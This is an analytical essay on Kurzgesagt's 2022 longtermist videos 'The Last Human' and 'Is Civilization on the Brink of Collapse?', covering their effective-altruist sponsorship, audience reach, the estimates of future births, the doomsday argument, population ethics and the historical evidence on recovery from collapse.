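# Kurzgesagt's videos "The Last Human" and "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?"

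## Who made the two videos, who paid for them, and who watched?

Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell is an animation studio in Munich that makes short narrated cartoons about science, history and philosophy for YouTube. The designer Philipp Dettmer started the channel in July 2013, soon after finishing his degree. Ten years later about seventy people worked at the studio, according to Wikipedia's *Kurzgesagt*, and by 5 December 2025 the English-language channel had 25 million subscribers and 3.5 billion views.

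In the summer of 2022 the channel published two videos about humanity's long-term future. "The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future", released on 28 June, estimates how many people may yet be born and argues that their number makes the present an unusually important time. "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?", released on 16 August, concludes that people could probably rebuild a civilization that had lost its institutions and technology.

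The sponsors of both videos came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, and then do it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for "The Last Human". The philosopher William MacAskill, who teaches at Oxford and helped to found the movement, sponsored "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" to launch his book *What We Owe the Future*. Effective altruists work on many problems, including malaria and factory farming, and many of them have no special interest in the distant future. MacAskill's book defends longtermism, the more specific view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

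Longtermists tend to worry most about existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its long-term potential. A war that killed half of humankind would be an unprecedented horror, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants recovered. That is why a video about recovery from collapse could be used to launch a book about longtermism.

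### How the studio works and earns its living

The channel lost money for its first few years. Dettmer and a few friends from university worked for clients by day and on the cartoons by night, 80 to 100 hours a week, according to Kurzgesagt's March 2023 video *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*. Then the channel gained its first sponsors, a growing audience and support through Patreon, a service through which viewers pay creators a regular sum. It broke even in 2015, and the founders set up a company and hired full-time staff.

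The cartoons are expensive to make. Kurzgesagt told its Patreon supporters that an average video took about 150 hours of work in 2013 and about 1,200 in 2021. Part of that time goes into research. The studio bases its scripts on scientific papers, asks experts to check the scripts and publishes a list of sources with each video. It started the expert checks only after some embarrassments. In 2019 Dettmer's team admitted that experts had not reviewed all of its early work, and withdrew two videos from 2015, one on addiction and one on the European refugee crisis.

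Kurzgesagt offers outside organizations two kinds of sponsorship, described in *Let's create together!*, its page for prospective partners. Companies with a product to sell can buy a sponsored card at the end of a video. A sponsor who covers the production costs of a whole video gets a credit on it, and the studio adds that it loves to work with "like-minded people who share our interest in relevant topics". The page lists the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Templeton Foundation and Open Philanthropy among its past partners, and "The Last Human" comes first among its featured projects.

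### The contracts

Most of the money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) distributes comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its first agreement with the studio dates from December 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* lists the amount as €2,413,800 over two years, about $2.65 million, for videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". Kurzgesagt also planned to use the money to translate existing videos.

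A larger grant followed within months. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* (2022), the funder committed another €2,658,344 ($2,978,000) in March 2022 for short clips on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The terms were looser, as only some of the clips would deal with effective altruism or the long-run future. (Wikipedia's article lists the grant as €2.97 million, which is the dollar amount with the wrong currency sign.) By the time "The Last Human" appeared, Open Philanthropy had committed about €5.07 million to the studio.

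Both agreements were contracts, though many people, including Wikipedia's editors, call them grants. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish pages about its contractors but made an exception for Kurzgesagt. The distinction between a contract and a grant matters somewhat here, because a grant to the studio's general budget would leave it free to make videos on any subject. These contracts paid for a specified kind of work, and the description of the first one named the funder's own field.

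Kurzgesagt credits a partnership with "the Open Philanthropy Project" in the description of its video *The Last Human* (2022). On its website, in *The Last Human on Earth*, the studio calls the video sponsored and gives a shared interest in the far future as the reason for the sponsorship.

Open Philanthropy probably helped pay for Kurzgesagt's new translated channels, though this is an inference. In a comment under "The Last Human", the studio announced channels in six more languages (Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean), bringing its total to nine. It mentioned the cost of translation and asked viewers to spread the word so that the new channels could last, but it did not mention Open Philanthropy. However, the December 2021 contract covered translation, and according to Wikipedia, the studio later said that Open Philanthropy's money was going into it.

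MacAskill sponsored the collapse video, which went up on the day his book came out in the United States. It included a cartoon of him and closed with a plug for the book and a large banner reading "Effective Altruism". Some of the first viewers complained in the comments that it looked like publicity for the book, which was reasonable given the timing alone.

### Did the money shape the message?

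In December 2022 the YouTuber thehatedone called Kurzgesagt "a major tool for propaganda of their billionaire sponsors" in a long video essay. The YouTuber estimated that the studio had taken $7 million from billionaires' funds, compared with $3.5 million from Patreon supporters over the channel's whole history.

The $7 million figure looks somewhat high. The essay cites three agreements worth about $6.2 million in total: the two Open Philanthropy contracts and one for $570,000 over 49 months, listed in the Gates Foundation's *Kurzgesagt* (2015). The first Open Philanthropy contract ran for two years, so the studio may not have received all of that money by the time of the essay. The comparison with Patreon also leaves out the other ways viewers pay the studio, mainly by buying its posters and toys.

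The Gates Foundation's policy and advocacy division paid Kurzgesagt "to advocate and communicate for" more and better-spent funding of global health research. That stated purpose supports the critic's case more than any funding total does, because it means the foundation was paying for advocacy, even if for a cause most people would approve of.

Kurzgesagt replied in a January 2023 statement, which Wikipedia's article summarizes. The studio said that between 2020 and 2022, 65% of its income came from its audience, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24% came from commercial and institutional sponsorships and grants. It also said that its own staff did all the research, that no sponsor or donor had any editorial influence, and that it made this a condition of every deal.

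The percentages are plausible. If the full €5.07 million from Open Philanthropy arrived within those three years, and sponsorships and grants of every kind made up 24% of income, then total income was at least €21 million, or €7 million a year. That is not an outlandish budget for a studio of about seventy people. But the 24% combines soft-drink adverts with philanthropic contracts, so one funder could have supplied most of it. It is also an average that includes 2020 and nearly all of 2021, when there was no Open Philanthropy contract, so the philanthropic share in 2022 could have been well above the average. Advertising revenue is audience money only in the sense that advertisers pay to reach the audience.

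The promise of editorial independence is probably true as far as it goes, but a funder can also influence a studio's output by choosing the subject and the partner. Even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever touched a script, its contract would still have committed a studio with an enormous audience to making several videos about the long-run future when it might have made them about something else. A writer for the online magazine An Injustice!, who admires the channel's research, argues that most of its videos rest on a philosophy that goes beyond the scientific method. If that is right, a funder with similar views ("like-minded" is the studio's own word) would not need to change the studio's message, because it could pay for more of what the studio already liked to say.

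Some supporters of the funder did hope for more than that. Lizka's *Kurzgesagt* (2022) opened a thread on "The Last Human" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the day the video came out. One commenter, Anton Rodenhauser, suggested that effective altruists take jobs at the studio and "steer them to create even more EA-aligned content", though nothing suggests that anyone did. Another, William Kiely, was annoyed that the video covered asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease but left out AI, which he called "the elephant in the room". The omission is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't dictate the script, since it has a whole programme on the risks of advanced AI and would presumably have wanted the subject mentioned. But Kiely wondered whether the makers had left AI out to keep viewers optimistic, and in that case the omission isn't evidence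 either way about who controlled the script.

On this evidence, "propaganda" is too strong a word. Open Philanthropy openly paid a studio that was already inclined towards the subject to draw attention to it. Knowing who sponsored the videos isn't enough to judge whether they argue fairly.

### Views

"The Last Human" had 4.2 million views by 4 July 2022, six days after its release, about a third of the 12,386,076 it had by May 2024. The collapse video drew 1.2 million views on its first day.

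These view counts are huge for moral philosophy but normal for Kurzgesagt. By late 2025 the channel had published about 310 videos, and its 3.5 billion views average out to roughly 11 million per video. The average is crude, since it mixes short clips with full videos and is raised by a few very popular ones, such as the studio's coronavirus explainer, which has over 89 million views. Still, it suggests that people watched because these were Kurzgesagt videos, and that longtermism did little to attract or repel them.

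The view counts also overstate how many people watched the videos in full, because one person can account for several views and many people leave early. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) assumed, after talking to creators, that the average view covers 33% of a video. One creator replied that a good 12-minute video of his had reached about 40%. Those figures come from smaller channels on a different subject, and Kurzgesagt may well hold its audience better. If the 33% applied to "The Last Human", the total watch time from its 12.4 million views would equal about 4 million complete viewings.

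### Clicks

"The Last Human" linked to an article on longtermism by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism. On 4 July 2022 Bella, who ran outreach at 80,000 Hours, reported in Lizka's thread that 3,134 people had clicked through and 85 of them had subscribed to the organization's newsletter.

The video had 4.2 million views at that point, so the click rate was 0.07%, or one click for every 1,340 views. Bella wrote that 2.24% of visitors then subscribed, but 85 out of 3,134 is 2.7%. The 2.24% rate would fit about 3,800 visits, so perhaps it was based on all visits, including repeats, while 3,134 was the number of people. The post includes no explanation. Either way, visitors from Kurzgesagt subscribed at a lower rate than the site's average of 4.2%. Overall, the video produced about one newsletter subscriber for every 49,000 views.

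80,000 Hours was spending heavily on outreach in 2022, and Bella and 80000_Hours (2023), in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, reported 167,000 new subscribers that year. A single sponsored placement with an unnamed creator brought in around 18,000, more than two hundred times as many as the link under "The Last Human" had in its first week.

The comparison is unfair to Kurzgesagt in one respect, because 80,000 Hours designed its campaigns to collect subscribers and offered a free book to anyone who joined, while "The Last Human" offered its viewers further reading. One commenter in Lizka's thread hoped that many thousands of viewers would be inspired. The numbers rule that out if "inspired" means that viewers promptly took an action 80,000 Hours could count.

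Click counts don't include viewers who searched for "longtermism" a week later, or who met the idea again at university and found it familiar. They also don't include people who came to think differently about the future without clicking, which may have been the main thing Open Philanthropy was paying for. Even the few who act can take a long time to do so. 80,000 Hours finds that people take about two years, on average, to change their career plans after first hearing of the organization. A count six days after release was too early to include these later effects. Clicks also don't show whether viewers understood the videos. One effective altruist watched the collapse video with friends who were new to the subject and reported that the friends came away confused about what longtermism was and how it related to effective altruism.

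### Did viewers become effective altruists?

Surveys of the effective altruism movement ask people where they first heard of it, which should help measure the videos' slower effects, but none gives a figure for Kurzgesagt. In Willem Sleegers and David Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, the most common source was personal contacts (22.6%), followed by 80,000 Hours (13.5%) and books, articles and blogs (13.1%). When a reader asked about podcasts, Sleegers and Moss went back to the written answers and found that Sam Harris's show accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts people named. They published no such breakdown for videos.

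The 2024 round of the survey puts a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who first found the movement through Kurzgesagt. *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube* (Brobin, 2026) reports that podcasts, TED talks and videos together made up less than 12% of first contacts. Videos other than TED talks accounted for only 2% of the men and 0.4% of the women who answered, and those figures cover all channels, including Kurzgesagt. The survey reaches people who joined the movement and stayed long enough to fill in a form, so it misses viewers who were mildly persuaded but never joined. Its results on recruitment are still consistent with the click data.

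YouTube might have introduced a larger share of younger people to effective altruism. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) covers 63 British teenagers who had won places on programmes run by Leaf, an organization for altruistic school pupils, and who already knew the term "effective altruism". Three named YouTube or a TED talk as their main introduction, and eight (13%) mentioned one at all. That sounds more promising, but the sample is so small that the true share could easily be half that or nearly double. These data don't separate Kurzgesagt from the rest of YouTube either.

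An older survey suggests that a larger audience may not bring more people into effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA* reports that 17 people in the 2020 survey wrote in that YouTube had introduced them to the movement. Nine named two French channels, Mr. Phi and Science4All, and two named a Polish one. Kurzgesagt, which had passed 10 million subscribers the year before, could account for at most six of the answers.

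## How does "The Last Human" count future people, and what follows from the count?

"The Last Human" makes a longtermist argument but never uses the word "longtermism". Viewers who wanted a name for the idea had to follow the link to 80,000 Hours. At the end, the narrator credits Open Philanthropy with supporting Kurzgesagt's new translated channels and says the funder's values "align with ours in many fundamental ways".

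Kurzgesagt published its calculations in a separate source document, where it thanks three advisers. Toby Newberry and Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on the long-term future, and Korbinian Rüger is a philosopher in Munich.

### The arithmetic

Kurzgesagt starts with the about 117 billion people born so far, an estimate from the demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub. To count future people if humanity stays on Earth, it multiplies about 125 million births a year by the number of years humans might have left. The United Nations projected that annual number of births in 2019 for the end of this century.

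| Scenario | Calculation | Future births |
|---|---|---|
| Humans last as long as a typical mammal species | 800,000 years × 125 million | 100 trillion (10¹⁴) |
| Humans last as long as the most durable mammals | 9.75 million years × 125 million | 1.2 quadrillion (1.2 × 10¹⁵) |
| People settle the Milky Way | 100 billion stars × 10 billion years × 100 million | 10²⁹ |
| The galaxy's resources support as much life as possible | 10⁴⁸ kg-years ÷ (10,000 kg × 100 years) | 10⁴² |

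The first result is 856 times the number of people born so far, which the narrator rounds to 850. Even the rounded number is too precise, because nobody knows how many people lived in prehistory. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) lists older estimates of past births as low as 55 billion, which would make the ratio about 1,800. Max Roser, who wrote that article, also arrived at 100 trillion future births, three months before the video came out. He assumed 11 billion people living 88 years each, which works out at the same 125 million births a year. The agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate, because he used the same UN projections and the same typical lifespan for a mammal species as the video.

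The arithmetic behind the estimate for a settled galaxy is correct, but the estimate requires people to live around each of 100 billion stars for the full 10 billion years.

The last row contains an error. Kurzgesagt got the number by dividing biomass, but the narrator says it comes from dividing the energy available in a galaxy by the energy one person needs. Kurzgesagt used the researcher M. N. Mautner's estimate that the galaxy could support 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years of life, where a kilogram-year is one kilogram of living matter sustained for one year. It then allotted each person 10,000 kg for 100 years.

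The 10,000 comes from the food chain. About a tenth of the energy at each level passes to the next, so Kurzgesagt reasoned that a human needs 10,000 times their own biomass in supporting plants and animals. But Kurzgesagt then used this ratio as a weight in kilograms, as if each person weighed one kilogram. A 60 kg person would need 600,000 kg, which lowers the result sixtyfold to about 1.7 × 10⁴⁰. The ratio should also have been 1,000, because Kurzgesagt placed humans at the fourth level of the food chain, which is three steps above plants. This smaller error partly offsets the first, and correcting both gives about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, a sixth of the published figure.

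A sixfold difference at that scale doesn't change any of the video's conclusions. The 100 trillion figure matters more because Kurzgesagt presents it as the conservative estimate.

### How conservative is 100 trillion?

The narrator admits that it is "pretty unlikely that birth rates will stay stable forever" but asks viewers to pretend they will. This assumption greatly affects the count. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and the UN projection behind the 125 million figure already had fertility just under two by 2100. If fertility stayed there, births would keep falling.

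Suppose women have about 1.6 children each, so that every generation is 0.77 times the size of the one before. At 125 million births a year, the first thirty-year generation has 3.75 billion people, the next 2.89 billion, the next 2.22 billion, and so on. All the generations add up to 3.75 billion ÷ 0.23, or about 16 billion people, which is one six-thousandth of 100 trillion.

*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) does this properly, with a model that follows each year's babies as they grow up, have children and die. It uses the UN's projection to 2100, then assumes that every country's fertility drifts towards the American rate of 1.66, and finds fewer than 30 billion future births. Roughly ten billion of those come before 2100, which explains most of the gap between this figure and 16 billion. The exact rate hardly matters, since any rate from 1.0, about the level of South Korea,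 to 1.8 gives 20 or 30 billion. On these numbers, about four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born, though the narrator has just told viewers that they live at the start of humanity's story.

Newer projections have moved further from the video's assumption. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while the 2019 edition projected nearly 11 billion around 2100. The 2024 edition puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that the world has probably already fallen below replacement fertility, mainly because of declines in low- and middle-income countries. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) reports in *新研究* (2026) that their model projects a peak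 of 9 billion in 2056. A lower peak would reduce the 100 trillion only slightly if births then held steady, so the total depends mainly on whether they do.

The assumption that humanity will last another 800,000 years is no more certain. The lifespans of other mammal species are a guide to natural hazards, but the narrator points out that humans can also destroy themselves with their own inventions. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. His estimate is an informed guess, and it covers more than extinction. But if the risk of extinction were one in six every century, humanity would last six more centuries on average. At 12.5 billion births per century, the expected number of future people (the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability) would be 75 billion. An expected total of 100 trillion would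 require a risk of about one in 8,000 per century.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher Thorstad makes this case against longtermist estimates in general. He grants longtermists the total view for the sake of argument, but thinks they have inflated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. He calculates that an Earth-bound future of 100 trillion lives shrinks to an expected 40 billion if existential risk is 20% per century, and to about a trillion if it is 1%.

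His point about repeated risk also bears on the narrator's remark that every day without self-destruction "may mean life for an unfathomable number of humans". If humanity gets through one dangerous century, it still faces the risk in the next. If the risk were otherwise the same every century, eliminating it for a hundred years would add, on average, only one century's worth of births, or 12.5 billion. Survival now would therefore be worth far less than the whole future, though 12.5 billion is still more people than are alive today.

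Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a 20% background risk and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. That is worse than his benchmark of $100 for the best global health charities. With a 1% background risk, the cost is $13 to $50, which is better than the benchmark. The case for spending money to prevent extinction is therefore weaker for people who think extinction is more likely.

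### Why longtermists still expect a vast future

The first longtermist reply is that fertility may recover. In *Perpetually Declining Population?*, jefftk (2023) thinks almost any extension of the population graph looks wild, but Geruso and Spears chose an especially wild one. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Geruso and Spears dismiss the possibility that later generations will want different things. Others expect religious groups with large families to make up a growing share of the population.

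Geruso and Spears have decent answers for the next few centuries. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children women have in their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9, and it has never risen back above two in any of them. Religious groups' large families are getting smaller too, and many of their children leave the group. But these records cover decades, and the video is about 800,000 years. Geruso and Spears also worry that a disaster could more easily wipe out a population of a few million or a few hundred million, so they don't believe the decline would continue smoothly down to the last couple.

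Another reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level once people learn to manage their technology. Thorstad mostly sets this hypothesis aside, which is a significant omission because his calculations change completely if it is true. Kurzgesagt's version relies on settling space. The narrator says that once people have spread across the solar system, only something like a nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst could kill everyone. That seems too quick, because settlers would take their weapons and quarrels with them.

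Settling space would also take time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models humanity expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad reworks the model by assuming that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out the next, which slows the expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light. Extinction risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century, instead of 1.3%, for Tarsney's longtermist spending to beat spending on global health.

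But longtermists don't need any of these replies to be likely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that only 16 billion more people will be born, and a 1% chance that fertility recovers, the danger passes and 100 trillion are born. The expected number is then about a trillion. Spears says in Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People* that depopulation is the most likely future, but that could be true without lowering the expected number much.

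Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, bases his estimates on this kind of averaging. He argues that a million years is a cautious average for humanity's future, because human-made risks could take away at most those million years, while safety could add hundreds of millions. He estimates at least 100 trillion future lives if people stay on Earth, and about 10³⁰ when he includes space settlement and digital people, who would live as software.

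Newberry also estimates the expected number of future lives for an extreme sceptic, who gives humanity no chance of settling the galaxy and a one-in-10,000 chance of filling the solar system. His answer, 10²⁸, looks like a mistake, since it is ten times his own figure for a fully settled solar system. Multiplying the sceptic's assumptions gives closer to 10²³, which is still a billion times the video's 100 trillion.

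In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) finds Thorstad unpersuasive. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that academic critics such as Thorstad give too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right. I think that objection is sound, though limited.

 

The 1% in the example is a guess, however, and as the imagined futures grow, smaller and smaller guessed probabilities can dominate the result. A 1% chance of 100 trillion people deserves some weight in anyone's plans. The same arithmetic gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁹ people a hundred thousand times more weight, and whether that chance deserves so much is much less obvious.

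### The doomsday argument

If 100 trillion people are still to come, everyone alive today is among the first 0.12% of humans. The narrator finds this encouraging because it puts viewers "at the very beginning of something big". According to the doomsday argument, which grew out of work by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter in 1983, such an early position is a reason to doubt that so many people are still to come.

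Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* starts from the same 117 billion births. If everyone who will ever live stood in a line in order of birth, and your place in it were random, there would be a 95% chance that you were not in the first 5%. In that case, the 117 billion people born so far make up more than 5% of the total, so the total is less than 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in about 17,100 years. The video's lowest estimate of future births is 45 times what this upper limit allows.

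In a simpler case, one box holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 100,000. Someone picks a box at random and draws ball number 4. The ball almost certainly came from the first box, where drawing a 4 was ten thousand times more likely.

One of Newberry's three replies is that the argument ignores how likely you were to exist at all. If ten times as many people ever live, being born this early is ten times less likely, but you also have ten times as many chances to be born. The two effects cancel exactly, so your birth position is no evidence about the total. A drawback is that anyone who reasons this way must favour theories with more people in them before looking at any other evidence.

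He also points out that the argument allows for an enormous future. It gives a 50% chance that the total number of people ever born will be more than twice the number born so far, a 5% chance that it will be more than 20 times as large, and a 0.1% chance that it will be more than 1,000 times as large. These chances shrink so slowly that the expected total is infinite, even though someone who accepted the argument would bet on a fairly short future. This is another reason to be careful with averages.

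Newberry's last and most useful reply is that the argument supplies, at most, a starting estimate for someone who knows only their place in the line. People know much more than that, about asteroids, weapons and birth rates, and should use it to revise the estimate. People also don't agree on who belongs in the line. Scientific American notes that also counting other organisms would push the predicted end much further away.

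### Are the unborn disenfranchised?

Near the end of the video, the narrator calls the unborn "by far the largest group of people – and the most disenfranchised". That description fits people who will in fact be born. If a company buries toxic waste carelessly today and it poisons someone in the year 3000, that person will suffer as much as a victim would now, and will have had no say in the decision.

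But the narrator is also talking about people who may never be born. The narrator says that somebody who might live in a million years "deeply depends on us today for their existence". A disenfranchised citizen exists and lacks a vote, whereas if humanity died out next year, there would be no hundred trillion citizens to lack anything. Roser also blurs this distinction when he writes of future people, "They will exist, they just don't exist yet", since a catastrophe would change whether they will exist.

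The video therefore doesn't distinguish the claim that future people's welfare counts from the claim that it is good for more people to exist. Most people accept the first claim, which is enough to justify cutting pollution or avoiding a ruinous war for the sake of future people. But counting 100 trillion missing births as a loss of 100 trillion lives requires the second claim.

The total view supports the second claim. On this view, adding a happy life makes the world better, so a future with more happy people is better, other things being equal. The argument depends on the lives being happy, which counting births can't establish. The narrator promises billions of doctors working on cancer, but a larger population would also have more patients. Still, more people may mean more progress, as Geruso and Spears point out, because most theories of economic growth link larger populations to higher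 productivity. The total view also implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody. Thorstad doesn't rely on such views, but he acknowledges that neutrality about creating happy people might undermine arguments based on even astronomical numbers of future people. Correcting the video's arithmetic would then not matter, because neither 16 billion nor 10⁴² unborn people would add to the case against extinction.

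MacAskill argues against this neutrality in *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that most people think it would be bad to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, so they accept that creating someone can make the world worse. It is then hard to explain why creating someone with a wonderful life could never make it better.

He also objects that neutrality leads to the wrong comparison between possible children. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a child now who would suffer from a chronic illness, or wait and have a different, healthy child. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two children must be equally good options. But surely it is better to wait. Defenders of neutrality can answer that having either child can't be ranked against having none, so the options aren't exactly equal. They then have to explain how to choose between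 options that can't be ranked.

These arguments seriously weaken the simplest person-affecting views, but they don't establish the total view. MacAskill is uncertain, and leans towards a compromise on which a new life improves the world only if its quality is above a low threshold. He also argues that longtermism doesn't depend on whether adding people makes the world better, because one can try to improve the lives of those who will exist anyway.

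The case for avoiding extinction holds even if we count only people alive today. If the risk this century were one in six, the expected death toll among them would be about 1.3 billion.

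## Does the second video show that civilization would recover from a collapse?

In "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?", Kurzgesagt offers past disasters and the things survivors would still have, such as seeds and books, as evidence that people would recover. Past disasters are weak evidence about a global collapse. The remaining resources make survival and farming look very likely, but the return of industry is less certain.

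### The argument

In the transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, the narrator starts with the Roman Empire, which held about 30% of the world's people before it fell. The narrator defines a civilization as a complex society with specialized labour, social classes and ruling institutions. Nearly all civilizations end, after 340 years on average. Today's global civilization is in some ways more vulnerable than Rome because its parts depend so heavily on one another. Most people alive today would die without industrial farming. If the survivors could never rebuild industry, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe.

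The video then gives encouraging examples of survival and recovery. When Rome fell, other civilizations carried on, including Aksum in East Africa and Teotihuacan in Mexico. No war, pandemic or natural disaster has killed much more than 10% of humanity. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's people and a third of Europe's, but the population recovered within two centuries, and the Industrial Revolution began two centuries after that. The atomic bomb killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima, and the city regained its population within a decade.

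A nuclear war or an engineered virus could be far worse, so the narrator imagines that 99% of people die. The 80 million survivors would include farmers, who could plant modern high-yield crops. Most high-tech industry would stop, because it needs enormous demand and supply chains that cross continents. But survivors could take old machines apart to learn how they worked, and much of the knowledge in the world's 2.6 million libraries would remain. The first industrial revolution came 12,000 years after farming began, so the narrator thinks a second shouldn't be too hard, "at least on evolutionary timescales". It would need easily reached coal, which the narrator wants people to leave in the ground as "civilization insurance".

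The narrator concludes that recovery is likely but the risks are still "unnervingly high", and compares humanity to a drunk teenager speeding around blind corners without a seat belt.

Most of this follows the collapse chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. The book's online *End Notes* contain several qualifications that the script leaves out.

| Step | In the video | In the book's notes |
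|---|---|---|
| Lifespan of a civilization | 340 years | 336 years |
| Hiroshima | Population recovered within a decade | 255,000 to 343,000 people before the bomb, 357,000 by 1955; MacAskill chose the example for its speed |
| 80 million survivors | Enough to include many farmers | About the world population of 2500 BC, but falling to that number may be more dangerous than growing to it |
| Libraries | 2.6 million worldwide | At least 230,000 in countries with no nuclear-armed ally |
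| Return of industry | Shouldn't be that hard | Nobody knows when, or whether, other societies would have industrialized by themselves |
| Coal | Using it up could hinder recovery | Surface reserves still hold about as much energy as all the fossil fuel burned from 1800 to 1980 |

### Where the 340 years come from

MacAskill's notes cite "Stanaway et al. 2018" for the 336-year average. The blog post *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations* reports the same average from a 2019 graphic by Luke Kemp, who researches societal collapse at Cambridge. The exact match suggests that the number is Kemp's and the citation is a mistake.

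Kemp had to invent a definition of civilization for his graphic. Open Culture's *The Lifespan of Ancient Civilizations Detailed in a Handy Infographic* quotes his definition, which requires agriculture, multiple cities, military dominance in the region and "a continuous political structure". A civilization therefore ends when its political structure does, even if the people, towns and language all survive. Kurzgesagt's definition has no such condition, so the narrator gives a lifespan based on a different definition from the video's own.

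Kemp has since switched from dating civilizations to dating states. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), he describes his 2019 data as incomplete and replaces them with dates for more than 440 states. Even these dates need care, because the end of a state in the dataset can mean a full collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne.

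The estimated average lifespan has barely changed. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) puts it at 326 years for states in general and 155 years for empires larger than a million square kilometres. He adds that most states did not end in societal collapse, whereas the narrator treats collapse as "the rule, not the exception".

The average lifespan doesn't set a deadline either. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, in the Bangladesh Post, describes the different conclusion that Kemp and his colleagues drew from 324 pre-modern states. Neither result shows how old the present global civilization is, or whether it ages like a kingdom.

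Correcting the figure makes collapse look rarer. But it also weakens the video's case for resilience, because recovering from a change of dynasty is weak evidence that a civilization could recover from a collapse.

### Can a regional disaster stand in for a global one?

Hiroshima recovered with the rest of Japan still able to supply food, railways and builders. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half preserved much of its learning and law. In a global collapse, no unharmed region would be left to send food or preserve books. The narrator is right that no collapse has ever derailed global civilization, but a single global civilization has existed only recently.

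The Black Death covered a larger area, but it left tools, buildings and fields intact. MacAskill's notes mention a theory that it sped up growth, since each survivor had more land and European wages more than doubled over the next century. A farming economy can gain from having fewer people in this way, but an industrial economy might lose because, as the narrator says, many of its factories make sense only when they have billions of customers.

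The examples are also selective. MacAskill admits that he picked strikingly quick recoveries, and his note on Hiroshima describes large areas still in ruins years later. Elsewhere in What We Owe The Future, he notes that the Taino people of Hispaniola were virtually extinct within fifty years of Columbus's arrival. The human population recovered after the conquest of the Americas, but many of the societies there never did. Past disasters are also a biased sample, because any civilization that can look back on them must have survived them or recovered.

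Some viewers complained that the video left out the Bronze Age collapse, which is probably the most useful example. Around 1200 BC, Egypt, the Mycenaean kingdoms in Greece and their neighbours traded closely and depended on one another. Kemp calls this world a Mediterranean miniature of the modern one, and it collapsed in less than a century. The book doesn't discuss it either, so Kurzgesagt's omission seems to come from there.

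### Who suffers in a collapse?

The narrator says collapse is "rarely nice for individuals". Kemp thinks this depends on who the individuals were. Palaces and written records come mostly from the rich, who had the most to lose, and he calls history based on them the "1 per cent view of history". After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, ordinary graves became richer, and a poet complained that the poor now owned tombs and beds while noble ladies were reduced to rafts.

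Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Ten years later, deaths in childbirth were down 30%, infant mortality was down 24%, and most measures had improved more than in neighbouring countries, but school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen.

These cases show that losing a predatory government can help its subjects, but not that losing an economy would. Somalis could still trade with the rest of the world, just as Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. People seem to have grown taller after the western Roman empire fell, but this may be because fewer lived in crowded, disease-ridden towns, and other signs of prosperity declined.

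Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much grimmer than past ones. Collapses have usually hit cities hardest, and more than half of humanity now lives in them. Three grasses (wheat, rice and maize) supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Collapsing states could also use around 10,000 nuclear warheads against one another. His 2019 article, reposted by Brewminate as *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, warns that a tightly connected economy is more likely to spread a crisis. Kurzgesagt agrees that interconnection is dangerous. If both are right, ancient collapses are a poor guide to a modern one.

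### Would the survivors be able to eat?

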